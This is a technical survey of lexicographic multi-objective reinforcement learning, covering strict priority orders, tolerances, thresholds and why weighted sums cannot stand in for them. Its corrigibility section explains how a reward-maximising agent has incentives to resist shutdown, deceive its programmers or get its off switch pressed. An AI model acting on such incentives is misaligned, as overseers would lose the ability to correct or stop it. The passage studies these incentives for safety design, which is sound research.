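# Lexicographic multi-objective reinforcement learning: algorithms, guarantees and corrigibility-first agents

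## Background: reinforcement learning with objectives in strict order

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard form, the reward at each step is a single number. Lexicographic reinforcement learning uses several rewards, ranked in strict order of priority. The agent maximizes the first reward, uses the second only to choose among the ways of acting that are equally good on the first, and so on down the list. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words with the same first letter.

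Many of the proposed uses concern safety. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car changing lanes, whose first priority is to avoid collisions, followed by keeping to its lane and then regulating its speed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same kind of ranking to training language models, where several reward functions score each text the model produces. In both cases, no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

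### Learning from a single reward

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state.

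Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward once for each step of delay, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds only about 0.37 to the total. Discounting also keeps endless totals finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in this case. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted total from there on:

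$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is this value averaged over the agent's possible starting states. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

Q-values are useful because an optimal policy can be read straight off them. Let $Q^{*}$ be the Q-values under the best possible policy. An agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^{*}$ acts optimally, and these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

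$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state that follows. The algorithm called Q-learning turns this equation into an update. After each step the agent moves its old estimate some fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards what it has just observed:

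$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The observed target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, and the estimate rises from 2 to 2.35. The agent stores its estimates in a table for small problems and computes them with a neural network for large ones. In both cases they are real numbers that keep changing slightly during training, which becomes a problem when the agent has to treat two of them as equal.

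Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is then a function with parameters $\theta$, typically a neural network, and the method estimates the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. Qiu and colleagues write this direction as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\Psi_t$ scores the action at step $t$, for instance by its Q-value. A step along $g$ makes high-scoring actions more likely. The formula never has to list all the available actions, so it also works where actions form a continuum, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

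### Several rewards and the lexicographically optimal policy

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$ with one entry per objective. Each objective $i$ has its own value function $V_i$, Q-values $Q_i$ and overall score $J_i$. Policies are harder to compare than with a single reward, because one policy may be better on the first objective and worse on the second. The most common solution is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results.

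A lexicographic order compares vectors without weighting their entries. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define it as ranking a vector $u$ above a vector $v$ if $u$ has the larger entry at the first position where the two differ. Later entries don't matter, so (0.3, 0) ranks above (0.2, 1000).

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, carry this order over to policies through a series of nested sets. Begin with $\Pi_0$, the set of all policies. Keep only those with the highest possible $J_1$, and call that set $\Pi_1$. From $\Pi_1$ keep only those with the highest $J_2$, and so on:

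$$\Pi_i = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} \;:\; J_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi')\right\}$$

A policy is lexicographically optimal if it is in $\Pi_m$, the set left after the last round. The priority is strict because each round maximizes only over the policies kept in the round before. Skalse and colleagues also allow a looser version, which keeps a policy if its $J_i$ is at most a small amount $\epsilon_i$ below the maximum.

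Computing these sets directly is generally intractable, as Qiu and colleagues note, so algorithms based on Q-values filter actions in each state instead of whole policies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates the filter with a driverless taxi picking up a customer. The first objective is to break no traffic rules, with −1 for a violation, and the second is the reward for the job. Stopping in the road has values (−1, 100). Driving on to a nearby parking spot has values (−1, 80) at 70 kilometres per hour, (0, 60) at 50 and (0, 40) at 30. The first filter keeps only the two legal speeds, and the second keeps 50 kilometres per hour because it has the higher reward.

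The filter works only with the right Q-values. The second objective's Q-values must be calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep respecting the first objective at later steps, so their Bellman update must maximize only over actions that the first objective allows. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns each objective's Q-values independently will act suboptimally for some objectives. With the right values, the filter is sufficient. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite problem with discount factors below 1 has a deterministic policy that is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. They illustrate such a policy on a small map where leaving some states carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. In one state, the policy rejects the richer route because it is riskier,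 and in another it takes the richer of two equally risky routes.

### Early history

Optimising by rank is older than most of reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation, breaks a decision with many stages into a chain of single-stage decisions, and it originally needed a numerical utility to maximise. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the number with preference relations, meaning judgements that one outcome is better than another, and gave conditions under which the stage-by-stage procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. A lexicographic ranking is a special case of such preferences. Mitten was thinking of problems such as public projects with many aims, and imagined a computer laying out the alternatives at each stage for a person to choose from. Mitten's model covered a finite number of stages, and Sobel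 extended it to infinitely many in 1975, according to the short history in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015).

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, applied ordered criteria to learning agents. Their running example is a hungry ass between two plates of food. While it eats from one plate, somebody may steal the other. The ass's first criterion is to eat enough to stay alive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. They observed that lower criteria matter only when the main one has several optimal solutions. To allow for this, they capped the first criterion so that any amount of food beyond the survival level counts the same. Later thresholded algorithms developed this idea.

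Gábor and colleagues experimented with tic-tac-toe, where ties on the first criterion arise naturally because a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss. The second criterion was to finish quickly. Against an opponent that moved at random, the learner with both criteria took an average of 3.28 steps in the games it won, compared with 4.19 for a learner with only the first criterion. The learner with both criteria also lost in fewer lines of play, but the researchers attributed this to better exploration, and the single-criterion learner did about as well once they gave it an explicit exploration strategy.

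### Why corrigibility might come first

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. The standard definition, from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), has four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to report the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must also be corrigible.

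An ordinary reward maximiser has reasons not to be corrigible. If programmers replace an agent's utility function $U$ with another goal, less of $U$ will usually come about, so the agent does better by the standard of $U$ if it prevents the change. This holds even if the agent knows that $U$ is not what the programmers intended. The case for ranking corrigibility above the task is that people will sometimes specify the wrong task reward and need to correct it. If task reward can outweigh corrigibility, a large enough faulty reward can lead the agent to resist correction. Soares and colleagues think that failure to make an agent corrigible would justify abandoning a project. For an agent with a shutdown button, they rank the task last, so the agent should maximise its ordinary utility only after it has met their four conditions about the button.

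They also show that it is hard to combine both aims in one number. In their model, the agent receives its task utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. A payoff that is too low gives the agent an incentive to prevent the press, for example by deceiving the programmers, and one that is too high gives it an incentive to get the button pressed, possibly by doing something alarming. In the simplest case, a payoff equal to the utility available without a press removes both incentives, but the designer has to set it to exactly that value.

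When corrigibility ranks strictly above the task, no amount of task reward can make up for resisting shutdown if doing so lowers the corrigibility value at all. But the ranking does not ensure that the top reward measures the right thing. For example, a top-ranked reward for obeying the shutdown button could give the agent a reason to have the button pressed. Soares and colleagues were sceptical of penalties for deception on similar grounds, because an agent with a motive to mislead will search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition does not cover. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest a narrower top objective, which is for an AI system to stay inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment).

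### Three actions and the problem of ties

For example, an agent that puts corrigibility first and its task second might have to choose once among three actions. Each action's corrigibility value could be the probability that the off switch still works afterwards.

| Action | Corrigibility | Task | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.99 | 5 | 5.99 |
| C | 0.50 | 100 | 100.50 |

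Under strict order the agent takes A, which has the highest corrigibility value, whatever the task values are. If the designer treats corrigibility values within 0.02 of the best as equal, A and B tie, and the agent takes B because it has the higher task value. If the agent maximises the plain sum, it takes C, which has an even chance of losing the off switch. With other weights, it would take A or B.

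Action A earns nothing on the task, and many designers would prefer B. Wray and colleagues call a pure lexicographic order too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. Even designers who want exactly the strict order face a second problem, which comes from estimation.

If we add a fourth action D with true values (1.00, 3), it ties with A on corrigibility and is better on the task, so D is the lexicographically optimal choice. But the agent has only estimates, and after long training its corrigibility estimates might be 1.0001 for A and 0.9998 for D. A strict comparison then discards D at the first filter, and the agent takes A. In another training run the noise might favor D, and the agent would take D, again without comparing the actions on the task. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* makes the same point with Q-values of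 0.999 and 0.998 that have not fully converged. Real-valued estimates are almost never exactly equal, so a learning algorithm that compares them strictly almost always ignores the lower objectives.

The taxi example avoided this problem because its values were idealised, and two actions had a violation value of exactly 0. Rewards in whole units, such as the result of a tic-tac-toe game, produce exact ties more often than probabilities do. But the agent still estimates expected totals by averaging over many uncertain futures, so the estimates are rarely exactly equal. It therefore needs some margin within which it treats values as tied for the second objective to affect its choices.

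### Threshold, slack and tolerance

Designers use three kinds of margin. A threshold is a fixed level of an objective above which the agent ignores further gains. With a threshold $c$ on corrigibility, the agent compares $\min(V_1, c)$ instead of $V_1$. Slack is the loss from an objective's best achievable value that the designer accepts in order to improve lower-priority objectives. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, while a requirement to take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible time sets a slack. A tolerance is a small numerical margin within which two estimates count as tied. It allows for imprecise estimates, so a designer with perfect estimates would set it to zero.

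The size of the margin matters as much as its kind, as the original three actions show:

| Rule for corrigibility | Actions left for the task to decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | A | A |
| Tolerance of 0.001 | A | A |
| Slack of 0.02 | A, B | B |
| Threshold of 0.95 | A, B | B |
| Slack of 0.60 | A, B, C | C |

The threshold and the slack both allow B here, but they can give different results when circumstances change. Suppose a fault removes A and B, and the best remaining action scores 0.60 on corrigibility. No action reaches the threshold of 0.95, so no score is capped and the agent strictly maximises corrigibility. A slack of 0.02 is measured from the best available score, so it still allows any action that scores at least 0.58. Choosing a threshold also requires some idea of what is attainable. If the threshold is higher than any score the agent can achieve, it never produces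 a tie, and if it is too low, it allows actions that are much worse than necessary. Skalse and colleagues consider it an advantage of purely lexicographic methods that the designer can ask for the safest possible policy without knowing in advance how safe that is.

Slack can also depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues describe a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the car prioritizes those roads with no slack. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with a little slack so that the route can include more roads where it can drive itself.

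Slack and tolerance are implemented the same way: the agent keeps every action whose estimated value is within some distance of the best, then moves on to the next objective. The literature often doesn't distinguish them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) calls its margin a tolerance in one place and a slack parameter in another. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* recommends a single margin both to absorb estimation error and to make the agent less strict about rules. In its example, three actions have values (0, 10), (−0.2, 15) and (−1, 20), where the first number is for violations and the second is for the task. With a margin of 0.3, the agent chooses the second action and accepts a real increase in expected violations.

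The two uses differ in whether the margin is smaller than the value gap, the smallest nonzero difference between the true values of two options on an objective. Among A, B and C, the gap on corrigibility is 0.01. If the estimates are accurate enough, a margin below 0.01 can merge only options that are truly equal, so it leaves the strict order intact. A margin of 0.02 merges A with B and gives up some corrigibility for the task. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that in general nobody can determine this gap before training, so a designer who sets a small tolerance may have granted slack without knowing it.

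## Whether a weighted sum can replace a strict order

In any one finite problem, a large enough weight on the first objective makes a weighted sum pick a lexicographically optimal policy. But a weight that works in one problem can fail in another, and no single-number reward can express a strict priority across all of them. If one could, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which maximize a single reward, would suffice, and there would be little need for special methods with thresholds, slack or tolerances.

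### A large enough weight

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so their scores on the first objective take only finitely many values. Unless all the scores are equal, the value gap between them, written $\delta_1$ here, is therefore above zero. Let $R_2$ be the range of the second objective, from the lowest $J_2$ of any policy to the highest. The designer puts a weight $w$ on the first objective and maximizes

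$$J_w(\pi) = w\,J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi)$$

Now compare two deterministic policies, where $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ on the first objective. Then $\pi$ leads by at least $\delta_1$ on the first objective and trails by at most $R_2$ on the second, so

$$J_w(\pi) - J_w(\pi') \;\ge\; w\,\delta_1 - R_2$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $w > R_2/\delta_1$. With such a weight, the policy that is better on the first objective has the higher sum. If two policies tie on the first objective, the weighted terms cancel and the sum ranks them by the second objective. The sum therefore ranks the deterministic policies exactly as the strict order does. Randomized policies don't change the optimum, because their pairs of scores are averages of the pairs that deterministic policies achieve.

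In the example with three actions, A has values (1.00, 0), B has (0.99, 5) and C has (0.50, 100), with corrigibility first and the task second. The range of the task is 100 and the gap on corrigibility is 0.01, so any weight above 10,000 is sufficient. But any weight above 500 also preserves the order, since A beats B when $0.01w > 5$, or $w > 500$, and B beats C when $0.49w > 95$, or $w$ is above about 194. The formula gives a weight 20 times larger than necessary because it combines the smallest corrigibility gap, between A and B, with the largest task difference, between A and C.

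If C's task value rises to 100,000, the choices change:

| Weight on corrigibility | Choice if C's task value is 100 | Choice if it is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 194 | C | C |
| About 194 to 500 | B | C |
| 500 to 200,000 | A | C |
| Above 200,000 | A | A |

With a weight of 1,000, the agent would have chosen A before the task value changed. With the new task value, C scores 100,500 and A still scores 1,000, so the agent chooses C and accepts an even chance of losing the off switch. The strict order picks A in both cases. B no longer appears in the last column because any weight low enough to favor B over A is far too low to favor B over C. No weighted sum therefore selects B, although a slack of 0.02 on corrigibility still would.

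The derivation also needs a finite set of options. Suppose the agent can choose any number $x$ between 0 and 1, with corrigibility $1 - x^2$ and task value $x$. The strict order picks $x = 0$. The weighted sum is highest at $x = 1/(2w)$, which is above zero for every finite weight. The loss of corrigibility is then $1/(4w^2)$, or one in a million at a weight of 500, so a large weight comes close to the strict order without matching it. The value gap here is zero because $x$ can be arbitrarily close to 0. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a path past a danger zone. A penalty for danger produces a shorter path that crosses part of the zone, while lexicographic optimization produces one that goes around it.

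### Preferences that no single reward can express

The negative results come from expected utility theory, which studies how an agent should rank lotteries, or sets of outcomes with probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's rankings satisfy four axioms exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of a single number. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that its rankings contain no cycles. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

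Strict priority violates the continuity axiom. Let $p$ be a safe outcome with a high reward, $q$ a safe outcome with a lower one, and $r$ a disaster. If safety comes first, $p$ alone is better than $q$, but any mixture of $p$ and $r$ with even a tiny chance of $r$ is worse, so no mixture is exactly as good as $q$. In *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954), Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and kept the other three axioms. The agent then still maximizes expected utility, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. Hausner's theorem also describes which changes to these vectors preserve the agent's ranking. For example, adding seven times the first entry to the second preserves it, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal.

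The theorem doesn't determine how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which the answer is two. They call it Safety First, and it assumes an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

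where $\prec$ means "is worse than". A finite penalty cannot satisfy this. Suppose the disaster counts as −1,000,000 and safe outcomes range from 0 to 100. A gamble that pays 100 unless disaster strikes then beats a certain 0 whenever the chance of disaster is below about one in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers that figure but never brings it to zero.

A two-entry utility of the following form represents preferences if and only if they satisfy Safety First, are continuous among the safe outcomes, and satisfy the other three axioms throughout. Each safe outcome gets $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and the disaster gets $(-1, 0)$. The expected first entry is the probability of safety minus 1, so lotteries are ranked first by their probability of safety and, when that is equal, by their expected utility among safe outcomes.

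To extend the result to decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness: what has already happened does not affect how the agent ranks possible futures, unless it has ended the process. The utility of a safe event $e$ followed by a future $\tau$ is then

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\;\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

Since $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future stays safe, a reward of 10 adds only 9 if there is a 0.1 chance of disaster later. The first entry has no discount, so a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens. However, their theorem that an optimal policy exists for all starting states assumes a discount factor below 1 on every objective, so it does not directly cover an infinite-horizon problem with this undiscounted safety objective.

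Shakerinava and colleagues' map with risky states, where the optimal policy gives up the richer route for the safer one, shows why the positive and negative results are consistent. Suppose the richer route adds 0.1 to the probability of disaster and $R$ to the expected reward. A penalty above $10R$ then makes an ordinary agent choose the safer route, but the same penalty fails on another map with a large enough $R$. Every finite problem has a sufficient weight, but no single weight works for all of them. Shakerinava and colleagues note that their analysis is about rewards that a designer specifies independently of the environment, and that simpler scalar rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

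The results also differ in which comparisons they cover. The sufficient weight guarantees the right optimum but can still misrank policies that fall short of it. Suppose the earlier action D, with values (1.00, 3), is added and the weight is 20,000, twice what the formula requires. A policy that takes D but has a one in 10,000 chance of taking C instead has a corrigibility of 0.99995 and a task value of about 3.01, for a weighted sum of about 20,002. Action A scores 20,000, so the weighted sum ranks this policy above A, while the strict order ranks it below. This matters for learning agents because training usually ends at a policy that is only close to optimal.

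Whether a designer should want to violate continuity is a separate question. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives allowing no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

### When the order changes from state to state

Wray and colleagues state in their Proposition 6 that the optimal policy in their lexicographic model may be one that no weighted sum produces, even in a single finite problem. This seems to contradict the derivation above, but their model has two features that the derivation lacks. It allows slack, and its priorities can change with the state, as in their example of a car that ranks its objectives differently when the driver is tired.

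The proof uses four states, two objectives and two actions, "stay" and "leave". The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. Objective 1 has priority in states $s_1$ and $s_3$, and objective 2 has priority in $s_2$ and $s_4$. The lexicographic policy stays in all four. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum leaves $s_1$ if $w_1$ is below 1/3 and leaves $s_2$ if $w_1$ is above 1/3. It can stay in both only if $w_1$ is exactly 1/3 and a tie-breaking rule favors staying. The other two states are built the same way but require $w_1$ to be exactly 2/3, so no single weight makes the agent stay in all four states.

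Wray and colleagues set both slacks to zero, so the counterexample depends entirely on the order of the objectives changing between states. A large weight on objective 1 would suit $s_1$ and $s_3$, but the other two states need a large weight on objective 2. Wray and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy in their model is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states with the same ranking acts as a player. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choices. When rankings differ between states, the policy is therefore more like a settlement between several players than the optimum of one ranking.

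An agent that ranks corrigibility first in every state has a fixed order, so Proposition 6 does not rule out finding a weight for it. Slack can make a weighted sum fail even when the order is fixed, as it did with action B when C was worth 100,000, but the paper's example does not show this.

### Why large weights are hard to use

To calculate a sufficient weight, the designer needs the value gap, which depends on the policies' true values. Even a problem with 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies. Discounting can also make the gap very small. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of one unit after 1,000 steps has a discounted value of about 0.00004. If an action earns a task reward of 1 immediately and loses one unit of corrigibility 1,000 steps later, the weight on corrigibility must exceed 23,000 to prevent the action.

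The range of the task reward is easier to control. If the designer limits it to between 0 and 1 at each step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Without such a limit, the designer has to guess the largest reward the agent might find, and a guess of 100 fails if C turns out to be worth 100,000. But limiting the reward does not affect the gap. To preserve its ranking, Nayebi's proposed reward for corrigible agents relies on a different kind of gap, between the weights themselves.

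Too large a weight is also a problem, because it multiplies the errors in the first objective's estimates. In the earlier example of ties, corrigibility estimates of 1.0001 for A and 0.9998 for D made a strict comparison discard D, even though D is better by 3 on the task. If the other estimates are correct, a weighted sum selects D with any weight between about 204 and 10,000, and it needs no tolerance. At a weight of 10,000, the error of 0.0003 contributes 3 points to the sum, which cancels D's advantage, and above that the agent picks A. But the formula $R_2/\delta_1$ requires a weight above 10,000, so if a designer follows it to protect the first objective, estimation error will make the agent pick A despite D's advantage on the second.

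In general, if $\delta_2$ is the smallest task difference that should still count, and $\eta$ is the error in comparing two options on the first objective, the weight must satisfy

$$\frac{R_2}{\delta_1} < w < \frac{\delta_2}{\eta}$$

Such a weight exists only if $\eta < \delta_1\delta_2/R_2$, which is 0.0003 in this example. A lexicographic filter with a tolerance of 0.005 would still pick D if the errors were almost as large as 0.005, since it compares corrigibility values only with each other. A weight of 500 would do about as well as the filter, but finding it requires knowing the task values of D and B, which the agent is still learning.

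Numerical precision also limits how large the weight can usefully be. Neural networks often store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. If C is worth 100,000, the formula requires a weight above 10 million. At that size, neighboring numbers in this format are a whole unit apart, so rounding alone could erase a task difference of 0.4.

The exchange rate between objectives still matters when they are learned separately. *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, 2025) bounds regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over the course of learning. The bound for objective $i$ contains the factor $1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1}$, where $\lambda$ measures the trade-off between conflicting objectives. With $\lambda = 500$, the factor is 1 for the first objective and 501 for the second. The trade-off therefore weakens the guarantee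 for the lower objective without affecting the guarantee for the top one. In a weighted sum, by contrast, an unexpectedly good trade can override the top priority.

### Weights for goals in temporal logic

Large weights work best when every objective is a yes-or-no goal. Temporal logic can state such goals for an endless run, for instance "never enter a dangerous square" or "visit a charging point infinitely often". Both examples are omega-regular goals, a class that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic. A policy's value on each goal is the probability of meeting it, so two policies' values never differ by more than 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, turned ranked goals of this kind into a single reward for Q-learning. They chose weights partly because of the problem of ties between estimated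 values.

The method monitors each goal with an automaton, a device with finite memory that marks certain steps as progress. A run meets the goal if progress occurs infinitely often. A tracker records which goals have progressed since its last reset, and the agent can claim a reward for this record. With probability $1-\zeta$, the run then ends with a reward equal to the sum of the recorded goals' weights. Otherwise, the tracker resets and the run continues without a reward. If $\zeta$ is close to 1, the run will probably have settled into its long-term pattern before it yields any reward. The expected reward is then close to the weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each goal.

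The lowest goal has weight $f_k = 1$, and each higher one needs

$$f_i \ge \left(1 + \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right) f_{i+1}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest value gap on any of the goals. With two goals this is the earlier formula plus 1. The extra amount ensures that the lexicographically better policy leads by at least $p_{\min}$ in the weighted sum, which leaves room for error. Errors occur because the run can end before it settles, and this can make each probability look too high by up to some $\varepsilon$. The ranking survives if $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights is below $p_{\min}$. With three goals and a gap of 0.01, the weights are 10,201, 101 and 1, and the error has to be below one in a million.

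Hahn and colleagues prove that with suitable weights and $\zeta$ close enough to 1, an optimal policy for the single reward is lexicographically optimal for the original goals. The agent cannot calculate these settings, however, because $p_{\min}$ depends on transition probabilities it does not know. Q-learning also needs a discount factor close enough to 1. A longer version of the paper, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), cites a general worst-case bound on how close it must be. For a problem with three states and transition probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound requires a factor within about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ of 1.

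The experiments used far milder settings, with a discount factor of 0.999 and weights that grew by a factor of 10 or 20 from one goal to the next. A factor of 10 meets the condition only if the value gap is at least 1/9. The method still found the right policies, each in under four minutes, including one for a drone mission with 732,672 combined states. The gaps were probably large, since the learned policies met the ranked goals with probabilities that were all multiples of 0.25. The researchers tuned the parameters by hand and had exact models to check the results against.

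One test put a robot on a grid where each move covered one or two squares at random. When visiting numbered squares ranked first, avoiding danger second and reaching a charger third, the robot met these goals with probabilities 1, 0.75 and 0.25. When avoiding danger ranked first, the robot always avoided it, but its probability of visiting the numbered squares fell to 0.5 and it never reached the charger. The 2023 version also tried keeping the numbered squares first and weighting the other two goals equally. The robot then had a 0.5 chance of encountering danger and always reached the charger. Designers can therefore rank levels strictly and still trade off goals within a level.

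A high weight cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Earlier researchers had claimed that a high enough ratio of penalties to rewards would make an agent meet a temporal-logic goal with certainty whenever that was possible. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that this method can miss the optimal policies, because the reward depends on how often the agent makes progress, which is irrelevant to such goals. A policy that makes progress every tenth step forever is better than one with a 0.5 chance of making progress at every step and a 0.5 chance of never making any. But if each step of progress earns a reward of 1, the better policy averages 0.1 per step and the worse one 0.5.

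When the model of the environment is known, an algorithm can optimize the objectives in order without using weights. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) first remove every action that no optimal policy for the main goal uses, then optimize the second objective in the reduced problem. In one example, a robot crosses slippery ice to a target while avoiding holes. A standard verification tool returned a policy with the highest possible chance of success that needed 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same chance of success needed 34. Removing actions is not always enough, because a remaining action, such as standing still, can preserve the chance of success without making progress. The second stage eliminates such delays by minimizing the number of steps.

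A task reward is usually a running total, not a yes-or-no goal. Hahn and colleagues suggest using weights for the ranked goals, then adding a discounted reward as the lowest priority with a method that filters actions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead ranks a temporal-logic goal above a long-run average reward, and proves that its reward scheme can bring the average within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best that the top goal allows. But the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that no finite sequence of actions can make the top goal impossible to achieve. This excludes a goal such as never disabling the off switch, because a single violation makes it permanently impossible to achieve.

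## Thresholds: treating an objective as satisfied above a fixed level

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning is the standard algorithm for objectives with thresholds. It can find policies that maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives cannot, whatever the weights. However, it lacks ordinary Q-learning's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy, and it fails on some very small problems.

### How the agent chooses an action

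The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective. In each state it looks up the values of every available action and caps them at the thresholds:

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min\big(Q_i(s,a),\, \tau_i\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$. The last objective has no threshold, so the agent always prefers more of it. The agent then filters the actions one objective at a time, keeping those with the highest capped value. Suppose there are three objectives, with thresholds of 10 and 5 on the first two:

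| Action | Values | Capped values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 3, 9) | (10, 3, 9) | Removed by the second filter |
| Q | (10, 6, 2) | (10, 5, 2) | Chosen |
| R | (15, 7, 1) | (10, 5, 1) | Removed by the third filter |
| S | (8, 9, 50) | (8, 5, 50) | Removed by the first filter |

R scores higher than Q on the first two objectives, but both meet the thresholds there, so they tie and Q wins on the third. The first filter eliminates S despite its score of 50 on the last objective.

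Capping also produces exact ties between estimates. With a threshold of 10, values of 12.03 and 11.98 both become 10, so the agent needs no separate tolerance for estimation error above the threshold. Below it, the comparison is strict, and small errors can determine which actions pass the filter. Qiu and colleagues point out that the filter only works for problems with a discrete set of actions, because it must compare every available action.

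### Learning capped or uncapped values

The 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues stores the capped values themselves. In the notation of Tercan and Prabhu, its update is

$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\tau_i,\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $A_{i-1}(s')$ is the set of actions in $s'$ that pass the filters for all higher objectives.

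Capping at every step changes what the agent learns. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, and the threshold is 10. Without discounting, its expected value is 10, which meets the threshold. But the update caps the 20 at 10 before averaging, so the agent learns a value of 5 and treats the action as unsatisfactory.

In a 2004 revision of their paper, made after Peter Geibel found a problem with the original, Gábor and colleagues warn that the capped values are only a lower bound. If a policy's learned value reaches the threshold, the policy is satisfactory, but the algorithm may miss the best solutions to the original problem. They also prove that the capped values satisfy a Bellman equation and that some optimal policy depends only on the present state. "Optimal" here refers to the capped recursion, so an agent can learn the capped values perfectly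 and still choose the wrong policy for the problem the designer intended.

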